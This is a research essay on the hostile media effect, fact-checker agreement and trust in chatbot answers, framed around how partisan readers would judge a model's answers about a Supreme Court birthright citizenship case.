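Vallone and colleagues offered two explanations for why opposing partisans might each find the same even-handed text hostile, one based on perception and the other on evaluation. Later researchers split the first explanation in two, making three. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of Trump's order on birthright citizenship both read a balanced answer about whether the Court was right.

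Under selective recall, each reader remembers mainly the sentences that count against their own side. The supporter of the order remembers the common-law rule and *Dred Scott*, and the opponent remembers Justice Thomas's argument about domicile. Under selective categorisation, they remember the same sentences, but one reader counts a sentence as helpful to the order and the other counts it as harmful. Under different standards, they agree about what the answer contains, and even that it gives the sides equal space, but each thinks equal space is unfair because their own side has the much stronger case. Someone who is sure that the dissenters' reading has no merit, for example, will think that spending three paragraphs on it favours the other side.

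The Beirut data gave some support to the explanation that the two sides judged fairness by different standards. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was, the two sides still differed sharply over its fairness. The data couldn't distinguish between the other two explanations. A student who reported that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable might have forgotten favourable ones, or counted as unfavourable some that another student counted as favourable.

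In 2004, Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart ran what Feldman describes as a more stringent test, and selective categorisation was the most viable explanation. Two further studies, from 2006 and 2012, also supported it. The explanation draws on an older theory of persuasion, in which strongly committed people have a wide "latitude of rejection", meaning that they count a broad range of statements as opposed to them, including many that a less committed person would find acceptable or have no view on. Feldman's caution, which matters for chatbots, is that some readers already believe the media in general, or one outlet in particular, is against them, and it isn't clear whether this belief makes them categorise sentences differently or judge by the outlet's name without considering the sentences.

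The explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is memory, a writer can repeat what readers tend to forget. If it is categorisation, a writer can look for sentences that both sides classify the same way. If it is different standards, rewording won't help much, because the reader objects to including the other side's case at all.

### A newspaper article and a student essay

Partisans often find support for their views in mixed evidence, which makes it puzzling that they find hostility in mixed news. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, which had mixed results on deterrence. Both groups accepted the evidence they liked and criticized the rest, and they ended up further apart and more confident in their views. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

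Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, tested whether perceived bias depends on the kind of publication. They gave the same information about genetically modified food to biotechnology researchers, who favoured it, and to members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Some read it as a national newspaper story and others as a college student's essay. Partisans in both groups saw the newspaper version as slanted against their side, while neutral readers called it fair, according to *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* from UW-Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences. Partisans did not see the essay as hostile, and on some measures they thought it favoured their own view.

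Gunther attributes the difference to reach. On this account, someone reading a student's essay compares it only with their own opinion and has a motive to find support in it. Someone reading a national newspaper also thinks about its other readers, and so looks for anything that could mislead them. Feldman reports later work with the same pattern, including a study by Gunther, Miller and Liebhart in which readers judged a national newspaper less favourably than a regional one. They concluded that hostile perception and biased assimilation are "two ends of the same continuum".

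This is a good explanation, but comparing a journalist with a student doesn't isolate reach, because the two also differ in skill, power and the motives people suspect them of. Gunther and Liebhart acknowledged that partisans might just have trusted the student more. Comparing two newspapers isolates reach better, though readers may also think of national papers as more political. The pooled evidence is suggestive at most. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a preregistered meta-analysis written as a master's thesis in Vienna, found a smaller effect for texts with low apparent reach, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

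### How large the effect is, and in whom

Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies in 2011 and found an average effect of r = 0.296, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.367. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.09, so the side a person is on accounts for very roughly a tenth of the variation in how they judge the coverage. Krismer criticised this analysis for its statistical method and for mixing experiments with surveys about "the media" in general, where nobody knows what coverage people had in mind. Krismer's own analysis kept only studies in which both sides judged the same material on a scale running from bias one way to bias the other. It expressed the effect as

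g ≈ (mean rating on one side − mean rating on the other) / standard deviation of the ratings,

with a small correction for sample size. Across 46 results from 23 studies, the average was g = 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Converted to the same scale, Hansen and Kim's figure is about 0.62, so the two analyses agree despite the criticism. If the ratings on each side follow a bell curve of the same width, g = 0.67 means that a randomly chosen supporter will see more slant towards the opponents than a randomly chosen opponent does about 68% of the time. Chance alone would make it 50%.

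That effect is real, but much smaller than the Beirut experiment suggests. The Beirut result (g = 2.24) is the largest of the 46 in Krismer's list, and five of the results are negative. About 80% of the variation was between studies, which suggests that the topic, the people and the material matter a great deal. Later studies also tended to find smaller effects, though the Beirut study may account for some of that decline because it is by far the oldest as well as the most extreme.

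People who care more about an issue generally show the effect more strongly. Hansen and Kim found this, though the effect persisted among people with little involvement. Krismer found no significant difference, but involvement is hard to code from published papers, and both analyses did it crudely. Researchers still disagree about which kind of involvement matters. Feldman describes one study that linked hostile perceptions to identifying with a group, while people who merely held extreme attitudes judged the coverage relatively favourably. Another, of South Korean students, found that the effect was predicted by the issue's connection to a person's values rather than by its practical consequences for them. If these results carry over, an expectant mother on a temporary visa, who has more at stake in *Barbara* than almost anyone, might be less inclined to find an answer biased than a citizen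 who sees the case as being about what kind of country America is.

In the United States, Republicans see hostile bias in the media more often than Democrats do. Eveland and Shah traced this partly to conservative leaders' long-standing complaints about liberal media, and partly to conversations in which like-minded people repeat those complaints.

For slanted news, researchers use a weaker version of the idea called the relative hostile media effect. Both sides agree on which way a report leans but disagree on how far. Gunther and colleagues introduced it in 2001 in work on the use of primates in research, and others have since found it in reactions to opinionated cable news. People who share a report's slant tend to underestimate it, so they are the most likely to absorb it without noticing.

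Partisans can see hostility in a report's content even when they don't see it in the outlet. Kaufhold (2024) showed material from Fox News and MSNBC to a US panel of 1,332 people. The Democrats and Republicans on the panel did not find the outlets hostile, but they did find the other side's content hostile. Baum and Gussin, by contrast, gave people an identical election story and found that liberals saw more hostility in it when it carried Fox's name, and conservatives when it carried CNN's.

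Participants in most of these experiments have to read what they are given. In a 2008 study by Mende, opposed groups each saw a balanced article as biased against their side when they had to read it, but their judgments did not differ significantly when they had picked the article themselves. Arceneaux, Johnson and Murphy found that letting people switch away from cable programmes reduced the effect but did not remove it. People who type a question into a chatbot have chosen to ask it, so they are more like the readers in Mende's study who picked their article than like the students in the Beirut experiment.

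### Machine bylines

Some researchers hoped that automation would reduce the problem. People often assume that a machine has no politics and so can't be biased, a rule of thumb that communication scholars call the machine heuristic. If readers apply it, telling them that software wrote an article should make the article seem fairer.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) found that people saw less bias in a balanced article when its byline named an AI instead of a journalist. Its two experiments took party into account when recruiting Americans, then grouped them by their position on gun regulation. Everyone read the same *USA Today*-style article, with three arguments for regulation and three against, under a byline naming a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Compared with the journalist's byline, the AI's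 lowered perceived bias on a seven-point scale by 0.53 points in the first experiment (408 people) and 0.38 points in the second (789 people), or between a quarter and two-fifths of a standard deviation. These figures exclude about a fifth of the recruits, who failed a check on the byline or the article's author, so they describe only people who noticed the stated author.

The AI byline reduced perceived bias among people with negative or middling views of AI, and the drop was largest among the most negative. It made no difference to fans of AI, the group Huh and colleagues had predicted would respond most. The researchers attribute this to sceptics giving the machine credit for writing a more professional article than they expected. Naming the journalist alongside the AI removed the benefit for most readers, although in the second experiment people who liked AI saw less bias under the joint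 byline.

An earlier experiment got a different result. In January 2021, Jia and Liu showed 511 Americans five favourable, five neutral and five hostile headlines about Donald Trump (*Algorithmic or Human Source?*, 2021). The headlines were credited to a staff reporter, "an automated journalism algorithm" or both, and each participant saw only one kind of byline. Partisans were people who supported or opposed Trump. Participants rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour).

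| Headlines | Byline | Trump's opponents | Trump's supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to Trump | Reporter | −1.98 | −2.91 | 0.93 |
| Hostile to Trump | Algorithm | −1.95 | −3.02 | 1.07 |
| Neutral | Reporter | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Neutral | Algorithm | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| Favourable to Trump | Reporter | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Favourable to Trump | Algorithm | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

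Both groups agreed on which way the slanted headlines leaned but differed on how much, which is the relative effect. With the neutral headlines, each group saw a lean towards its opponents, which is the original effect. The gaps between the groups were somewhat wider under the algorithm's byline, though Jia and Liu found no statistically significant difference between bylines in their main tests.

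Any explanation of why the byline helped in one study and not in the other is partly a guess, because the studies differ in several ways and no experiment here has varied them one at a time. Huh and colleagues asked about the author's bias, and readers can easily believe that software has no opinion on guns. Jia and Liu's main measure was about the headline itself, and "Donald Trump Lied About His State of The Union Ratings" sounds hostile whoever wrote it. The material also differed. A full article with matched arguments gives readers some evidence of fairness that a headline can't. However, Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman in which an AI byline indirectly made a bare headline seem less hostile. That headline, "8 Key Findings from Newly Released Report on Abortion", is neutral and makes no argument, so readers had little to object to.

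Trust is separate from perceived bias. In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, participants rated the credibility of three kinds of author before reading anything. They rated the algorithm lowest, at 3.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.19 for human reporters. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, found that people trusted AI journalists less than human journalists but saw them as less biased. Trust depends on competence and accountability as well as motive, so a reader can believe that a chatbot has no stake in immigration policy while suspecting that it has invented a precedent. A chatbot may therefore score well on a survey that measures only perceived bias, even if people would never rely on it for legal answers.

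These experiments are also dated. Jia and Liu did their fieldwork almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Cloudy and colleagues also published before the release. Huh and colleagues published in 2025, but they collected their data in September and November 2022. The idea of an AI author was new to the participants, and the researchers had to explain it. If sceptics saw less bias because competent machine writing surprised them, that benefit has probably faded, since few people are now surprised that a chatbot can write a decent article. The machine heuristic may also have weakened, because politicians have spent several years telling the public that AI models are "woke".

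### Predictions for legal answers

The claims below are inferences from studies of news. In studies of models' own answers, readers in both parties have tended to see a left-leaning bias, which looks more like the relative effect than the original one.

Which form appears should depend on the state of the law. In May 2026, before the Court ruled, a balanced answer on the meaning of "jurisdiction" should have drawn objections from committed people on both sides. Now that the Court has ruled, an accurate answer should produce the relative form. Both sides will probably agree that "the order is unconstitutional" counts against the order, but its supporters will see more slant in the answer than its opponents do. The opponents' approval is therefore weak evidence of fairness, because they are least likely to notice if the model has overstated the ruling, for example by reporting a six-vote majority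 on the constitutional question.

The people most likely to object loudly are those who identify with one side of the immigration debate and know the case well, such as campaigners and some lawyers. Most other users will probably object much less. In the 1980 survey, two-thirds of the voters thought the media had been fair. Republicans are likely to object more often than Democrats to the same even-handed text, because they have heard more warnings about bias. The people who complain to a developer will therefore not be representative of everyone who reads its model's answers.

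Complaints from both sides don't prove that an answer is balanced, either, because a moderately slanted text can still annoy both sides. Ron Seely, a Wisconsin newspaper reporter, told the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences that in a way he has done his job if both sides complain. But in the Beirut experiment, the neutral students thought the coverage leaned against Israel, and the pro-Arab students still complained that it leaned the other way.

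Selective categorisation predicts that partisans will disagree about the wording of individual statements that are true and look harmless. A supporter of the order may read "Three justices dissented" as "only three", while an opponent may take it to mean that a fringe theory now has respectable backing. Adding "four of the nine did not join the constitutional holding" would correct the supporter's impression but strengthen the opponent's. Loaded terms such as "illegal aliens" should cause less disagreement about the direction of a slant, because both sides can tell which way such terms lean. They should do more to produce the relative effect, in which the two sides disagree about how strong the slant is.

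No answer length is obviously safe. Knowledgeable readers will notice what a short answer leaves out, but each sentence added to satisfy them is another that somebody could categorise as hostile. And if readers also apply different standards, a fuller account of the dissents will lower approval somewhat among opponents of the order, even when they accept every word of it as accurate. Stray's survey question partly avoids this problem because it is only about whether an answer fairly includes the reader's own perspective. It doesn't protect against categorisation, since a reader can also misjudge the sentences about their own side.

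The effect of reach is the hardest to predict, because a chatbot's answer resembles both the essay and the newspaper. It arrives in a private conversation that the user started, which should push the reader towards biased assimilation. But the user may also know that the same model is answering the same question for many other people. An identical answer should seem more hostile when people read it as what the chatbot tells everyone who asks than when they read it as a reply to them. A screenshot circulating on social media should seem the most hostile, since its readers didn't ask the question and can see that many others are reading the answer. If so, test panels rating answers to questions they didn't ask will perceive more slant than ordinary users would.

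If people read a model's answer in a private conversation the way they read the student essay, a supporter and an opponent of the order may each take a vague, balanced answer as agreeing with them. Both would call it fair and the developer would record a success, even though one of the two readers would have misunderstood the law.

A chatbot's reputation should affect readers' judgments of bias as an outlet's name does in most of the news studies. Arpan and Raney found that sports fans saw less hostility in a balanced story about their team when it came from their hometown paper than when it came from a rival town's. In an Indonesian experiment, students saw the same article as biased against Christians when they thought it came from a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims when they thought it came from a Christian one. So the same paragraph about *Barbara* should look more liberal under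 the name of a chatbot with a liberal reputation than under a conservative competitor's name. Any advantage models get from seeming like mere machines should shrink as each acquires a political reputation. Kaufhold's result is a reason to keep this prediction modest, since it suggests that a single paragraph of unwelcome content can outweigh the source's name.

### What would count against applying the effect to models

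A failure to find the effect would mean little if the participants didn't care about the issue, as the researchers' own studies after the 1980 election showed. A fair test would need committed people on both sides of a live legal dispute, and a text that lawyers from both camps had already agreed was accurate and even-handed. Participants would be randomly assigned to read the text as either a newspaper article or a chatbot's answer, and all would be told that it had a large audience. If each side saw the newspaper article as biased against it, but both gave the chatbot's answer much the same rating, the effect would not carry over to models, at least for that kind of question.

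The test would need enough people for a null result to be informative. With about 35 readers on each side, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the average size, g = 0.67, at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 140 on each side, and showing that the chatbot's gap is smaller than the newspaper's would take even more. It would also count against the predictions if telling people that millions see the same answer did not change their ratings. Reach would then not be what makes a chatbot's answer seem hostile, and the comparison with the student essay would lose most of its relevance to models.

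## Does distrust of fact-checkers undo their verdicts?

Most research on the hostile media effect measures how biased readers think a text is. For a chatbot that answers contested legal questions, it matters at least as much whether people who suspect bias still believe the answer. The best evidence on this concerns fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and Snopes, which investigate public claims and publish a verdict on each. They are the closest precedent for a model that tells people whether a president's order is lawful, and many Americans think they take sides.

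People arguing about fact-checkers often confuse three questions: whether fact-checkers agree with one another, whether they treat the parties fairly, and whether people who distrust them listen to them. Each question needs its own evidence.

### The party gap in trust

In early 2019, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, reported that 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Both parties thought worse of news organisations in general, which 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said favour one side. Some of the distrust of fact-checkers may therefore just be distrust of journalists.

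In 2020, Pew asked whether people approved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. About 73% of Democrats approved and 71% of Republicans disapproved, according to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020). The answers also depend on how much power people think the companies should have, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 figures.

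Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, surveyed 1,000 people about their trust in fact-checkers and again found less trust on the right. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Republicans were less trusting whether the fact-checking organisation leaned right or left. Distrust was also greater among Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, scored higher on a reasoning test and had better web skills. Those traits made no difference among Democrats. As in the Beirut experiment, people who knew more saw more bias, though here only among Republicans.

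The partisan gap looks smaller when people judge particular verdicts. In an experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024), Americans rated their trust in individual fact-checks of social media posts on a scale from 0 to 1. Trump supporters averaged 0.56 and Biden supporters 0.64. Trump supporters found most of the fact-checks at least somewhat trustworthy, although only 28% of Republicans in Pew's survey had called fact-checkers fair. The two studies used different questions and samples, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a survey about a chatbot's reputation could badly underestimate how many people would accept a particular answer from it.

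### Do fact-checkers agree with one another?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checkers for rating a statement that contains several facts as if it were a single fact, and for calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They thought both practices reflected an assumption that political facts are never ambiguous, so that a politician who contradicts the checker must be lying. If they are right, checkers who work independently should often contradict each other.

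Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied with a study that found high consistency between checkers. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain that consistency as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski's logic is right, because agreement shows that verdicts aren't arbitrary, but checkers who agree may all be wrong in the same way.

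The early studies of agreement among fact-checkers were small and had mixed results. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Marietta and others in which three American checkers agreed that the climate is changing but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. In 2018, Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Only 10% of the statements had a verdict from both. The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less often on the ambiguous statements in between. An early version of Lim's work revived an argument among fact-checkers about whether to use rating scales. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, conceded that choosing a rating is an editorial method rather than a scientific one, and that editors' judgment may drift over time, like that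 of Supreme Court justices.

Lee and colleagues then made a much larger comparison. They collected every Snopes and PolitiFact article published between January 2016 and August 2022, more than 22,000 in all, and used software to find claims that both had checked. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 had a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, and the researchers read the other 228 to see why they differed:

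| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| The two sites use different rating categories | 98 |
| They focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes couldn't debunk the claim, but PolitiFact did | 13 |
| The verdicts really conflicted | 1 |

The only conflict was over a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to include any American. The two fact-checkers disagreed about whom the word covered, as the justices did about "jurisdiction" in *Trump v. Barbara*.

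Readers would see less agreement between the two sites than one conflict in 749 suggests. Someone who sees "False" on one site and "Mostly False" on the other won't know that the editors were looking at different parts of the claim. The sites also overlapped on only about 6.5% of their claims, so nobody can cross-check most of their verdicts this way.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* rated Trump's statements during his first term. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77% also appeared in the *Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. The two outlets agreed only moderately on how bad a falsehood was (r = 0.45). They almost always agreed on the claims PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the *Post*'s ratings of PolitiFact's half-truths looked almost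 random. For example, Trump's claim to have won environmental awards got the *Post*'s worst rating, but PolitiFact rated it half true because he had received a personal award for donating land.

Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact called true or mostly true appeared in the *Post*'s database. Markowitz and colleagues take this as near-complete agreement about what is true, but the *Post* recorded only falsehoods, so a statement could be absent because nobody there checked it.

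Checkers therefore seem to agree well on whether a clear claim is true, less well on how false a claim is, and often not at all on which claims deserve attention. Disagreement about which claims to check should matter less for a chatbot, because its users choose the questions, so nobody can accuse it of fact-checking only one party's speeches. But it still chooses which facts go into an answer.

### Does an uneven tally show bias?

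If fact-checkers rule against one party more often, they may be harder on that party, or its members may say more false things, and the tally alone doesn't show which. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that among statements American fact-checkers had examined, the false ones were 88% more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These figures count who is mentioned, not who is speaking. They could mean that checkers are quick to defend Democrats, or that more false attacks on Democrats circulate.

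To separate these explanations, researchers need a judge whom Republicans have less reason to suspect. Community Notes, the system that X uses in place of professional fact-checkers, comes close. Users who think a post is misleading can write a note explaining why, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. X uses a bridging algorithm to find notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful, because the larger camp would win every dispute if X simply counted votes.

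In the version that Wojcik and colleagues at the company described in 2022, the algorithm tries to predict each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous this user's ratings tend to be, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to people in general. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings without data on anyone's party. If users at one end of the scale like a note and users at the other end reject it, the product fᵤ × fₙ can explain their ratings, so iₙ stays low. When users at both ends like the note, the product can't explain their ratings, and iₙ has to rise. X shows the note under the post only when iₙ passes a threshold.

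Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person was connected to. Of the proposed notes, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that the algorithm accepted as helpful, 70% were on Republican posts, or 2.3 for every one on a Democratic post. The imbalance was largest on health (82% Republican) and smallest on the economy (64%).

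The most informative result is that the bridging rule raised the share of notes against Republicans from 60% to 70%. If Democrats were over-represented among note writers and proposed too many notes against Republicans, the rule should have lowered that share by filtering out some of the excess. Instead, it filtered out a larger proportion of the notes against Democrats. For example, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts passed. Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform.

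This is good evidence that the difference lies partly in the posts, and work on American politicians is consistent with it. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that untrustworthy sites made up 11.3% of Republicans' links in 2020–2022 and 0.3% of Democrats', according to one of the two separate site-quality databases it used. But for Community Notes to publish a note on a Republican's post, people who usually side with Republicans must support it. If they are more willing to admit a mistake on their own side than Democrats' usual allies are, Republican posts will get more notes even when both parties are equally accurate. The 2.3 ratio could reflect this, a difference in accuracy, or both. A random sample of posts also doesn't show which party makes more checkable political claims.

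The same reasoning applies to legal answers. If a model calls more of a Republican president's orders unlawful than a Democrat's, that doesn't prove it is biased, because the Republican may have issued more unlawful orders. Equal counts wouldn't prove it is neutral, for the same reason. To check for bias, a critic would have to compare the model's answers with what courts decided about each order.

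Community Notes also resembles a working version of Stray's equal-approval standard, and it shows that such a standard can block most proposals. Only about 9% of the proposed notes in Renault and colleagues' data passed. Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a similar system in April 2025. *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, recounts that a *Washington Post* columnist then submitted 65 notes about hoaxes and conspiracy theories, and Meta published three. The piece fairly objects that 65 notes can't show whether misinformation rose or fell on Meta's platforms, but they do show how often a system that requires agreement publishes nothing. A chatbot would not be useful if it left nine out of ten legal questions unanswered.

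### Do verdicts work on people who distrust the checker?

*Fact-Checking* (Walter et al., 2020) pooled 30 results covering 20,963 people and found that fact-checks made political beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 58% of the time, someone who has seen a fact-check will hold a more accurate belief than someone who hasn't. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a graded "truth scale", refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with campaign statements. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened it substantially.

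That average could hide a group of people who ignore fact-checkers altogether, so Martel and Rand looked for such a group. They ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a politically balanced mix of true and false headlines, presented as social media posts. In about half the experiments they rated how accurate each headline was, and in the rest they said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see fact-checker warning labels on most of the false headlines and others to see no labels.

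| | Everyone | Those who most distrust fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in willingness to share them | 24.7% | 16.7% |

Distrust reduced the labels' effect on belief by about half and their effect on sharing by a third. Martel and Rand saw no sign that the labels made distrustful people believe a falsehood more.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists several possible reasons why people act on warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. People may accept that a particular headline is false while staying sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or trust checkers' skill but not their choice of targets. They may worry that sharing labelled content will hurt their reputation. Some Republicans may report distrust in surveys mainly because Republican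 leaders distrust fact-checkers. The label may also prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice for themselves that it is implausible.

Which of these is right matters a good deal for legal answers. Readers who have been warned can often spot an absurd headline, but hardly anyone can tell by rereading "five justices held that the order violates the Constitution" whether the number is correct. If the labels worked mainly by prompting a second look, they would help less with legal claims, where the reader has to rely on the source or open the opinion.

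The labels in these experiments appeared only on false headlines, so the results can't show whether distrust would have protected people from a mistaken warning. Experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that fact-checking and similar measures can also make people more suspicious of accurate claims.

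### Do explanations help?

An explanation lets readers assess a fact-check instead of having to take a bare label on trust. Drolsbach and colleagues compared the two with 1,810 Americans, recruited to balance political leanings. Each person saw 36 posts, half of them misleading, in one of four randomly assigned versions. Depending on the version, every misleading post carried no fact-check, a flag from experts, a flag from the community, or a real note from X explaining what was wrong.

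| | Trust in the fact-check (0 to 1) | Rise in how misleading the bad posts seemed, against no fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

People trusted a flag without an explanation slightly less when it came from the community than when it came from experts, so the notes' advantage probably came from their explanations rather than from a preference for amateurs. But the experiment had no version in which experts wrote the explanation, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) also points out. A smaller experiment by Barman (2023), in *Does Explanation Matter?*, partly fills this gap. Barman showed 348 Americans headlines about COVID-19 and found that adding text from fact-checking websites could make warning flags more trusted,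 though the flags reduced belief in false headlines with or without that text.

Even with explanatory notes, a gap between the parties remained, with trust averaging 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust least among Trump supporters reading posts that suited their politics, by 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 points among Biden supporters reading posts that suited theirs. Adding reasons to a model's legal answers should therefore raise trust among supporters of both parties, but not to the same level.

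Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026), in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that people generally trust professional fact-checkers more than community-based ones. They also report that corrections met less resistance when the writer framed them as confirming what is true instead of refuting what is false. A model could easily do this by writing "Children born here to parents on temporary visas are citizens at birth" instead of "No, the president's order didn't take away their citizenship". Both contain much the same information, but the first gives the president's supporters less of a contradiction to resist.

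### Chatbots as fact-checkers

A 2026 study by Renault and others, summarised in *Fact-check?* (2026), counted 1,555,275 English-language requests on X for the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to fact-check something between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. Chatbots may be acquiring partisan audiences, as cable channels did.

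Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3, by now an old model, agreed with a given professional 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). But 59% is far below the agreement Lee and colleagues found between Snopes and PolitiFact. The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. Fact-checking organisations pick claims they expect to be able to settle, while chatbot users ask about whatever they doubt, including jokes, opinions and half-truths. Users' legal questions aren't chosen for being easy to settle either, so a developer should expect professionals to disagree about many of them too.

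Chatbots also cover posts that other systems miss. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts on which users had called in Grok overlapped with Community Notes. *Fact-check?* explains that Community Notes does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate. A chatbot can tell a user who doubts a true claim that it is true.

Whether people believe these replies may depend on what they have heard about the chatbot's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers instructed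 it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four screens. The first was blank. The second cautioned that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The third warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The fourth added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given money to re-elect Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump. The researchers used only true information to make the same chatbot look hostile to either party.

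Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the warning about training data, and 0.86 after the stronger warning, which included Altman. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22% with the stronger warning.

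The general caution had no measurable effect. This is encouraging for developers who want to admit that their models make mistakes, since the admission apparently does little harm if it doesn't mention a political side. It also suggests that suspicion of political opponents does more harm than doubt about accuracy.

Republicans who saw the blank screen were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, as one would expect after years of complaints about "woke" AI. Yet the stronger warning worked about equally well on both parties. Its effect looked larger among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect also did not depend on how strongly people identified with their party or how much they had trusted AI beforehand. A campaign that tied a chatbot to Trump might reduce its influence on Democrats just as much.

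DiGiuseppe and Robison then read the conversations for signs of why persuasion fell. People might have lost interest and written less, dismissed the model's evidence out of hand, or argued back. Another model compared pairs of transcripts, about 30 comparisons for each transcript, and picked the one in which the participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. A statistical model turned these choices into scores, assuming that a transcript with score a is picked over one with score b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive.

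This is better news for a developer than it sounds, because someone who argues is still reading the replies and gives the model a chance to answer the objection. However, the researchers paid participants to finish three rounds, so the experiment couldn't detect whether people who think a chatbot is working for the other party would close the window at home. People who saw the stronger warning did say they were less willing to have such a conversation again.

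Martel and Rand compared people who already distrusted fact-checkers with people who didn't, and those groups differ in many other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly chose which participants to make suspicious, so they can say that the suspicion caused the drop. But a paragraph and a photograph are mild compared with years of hearing that a source is against you, so the 28% figure could easily understate the effect of settled distrust.

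### How far this applies to legal answers

The research applies best when someone asks what settled law says. "Did the Supreme Court uphold Trump's order on birthright citizenship?" has an answer that anyone can check, like a claim about crime or spending. A supporter of the order who thinks ChatGPT leans left will probably still move towards the correct answer, though less far than someone who trusts it. The best available guide to the difference is the loss found in the two sets of experiments, about a half in one and about a quarter in the other, though neither involved law. Quoting the holding and linking to the opinion should help somewhat, given what Drolsbach and colleagues found about explanations.

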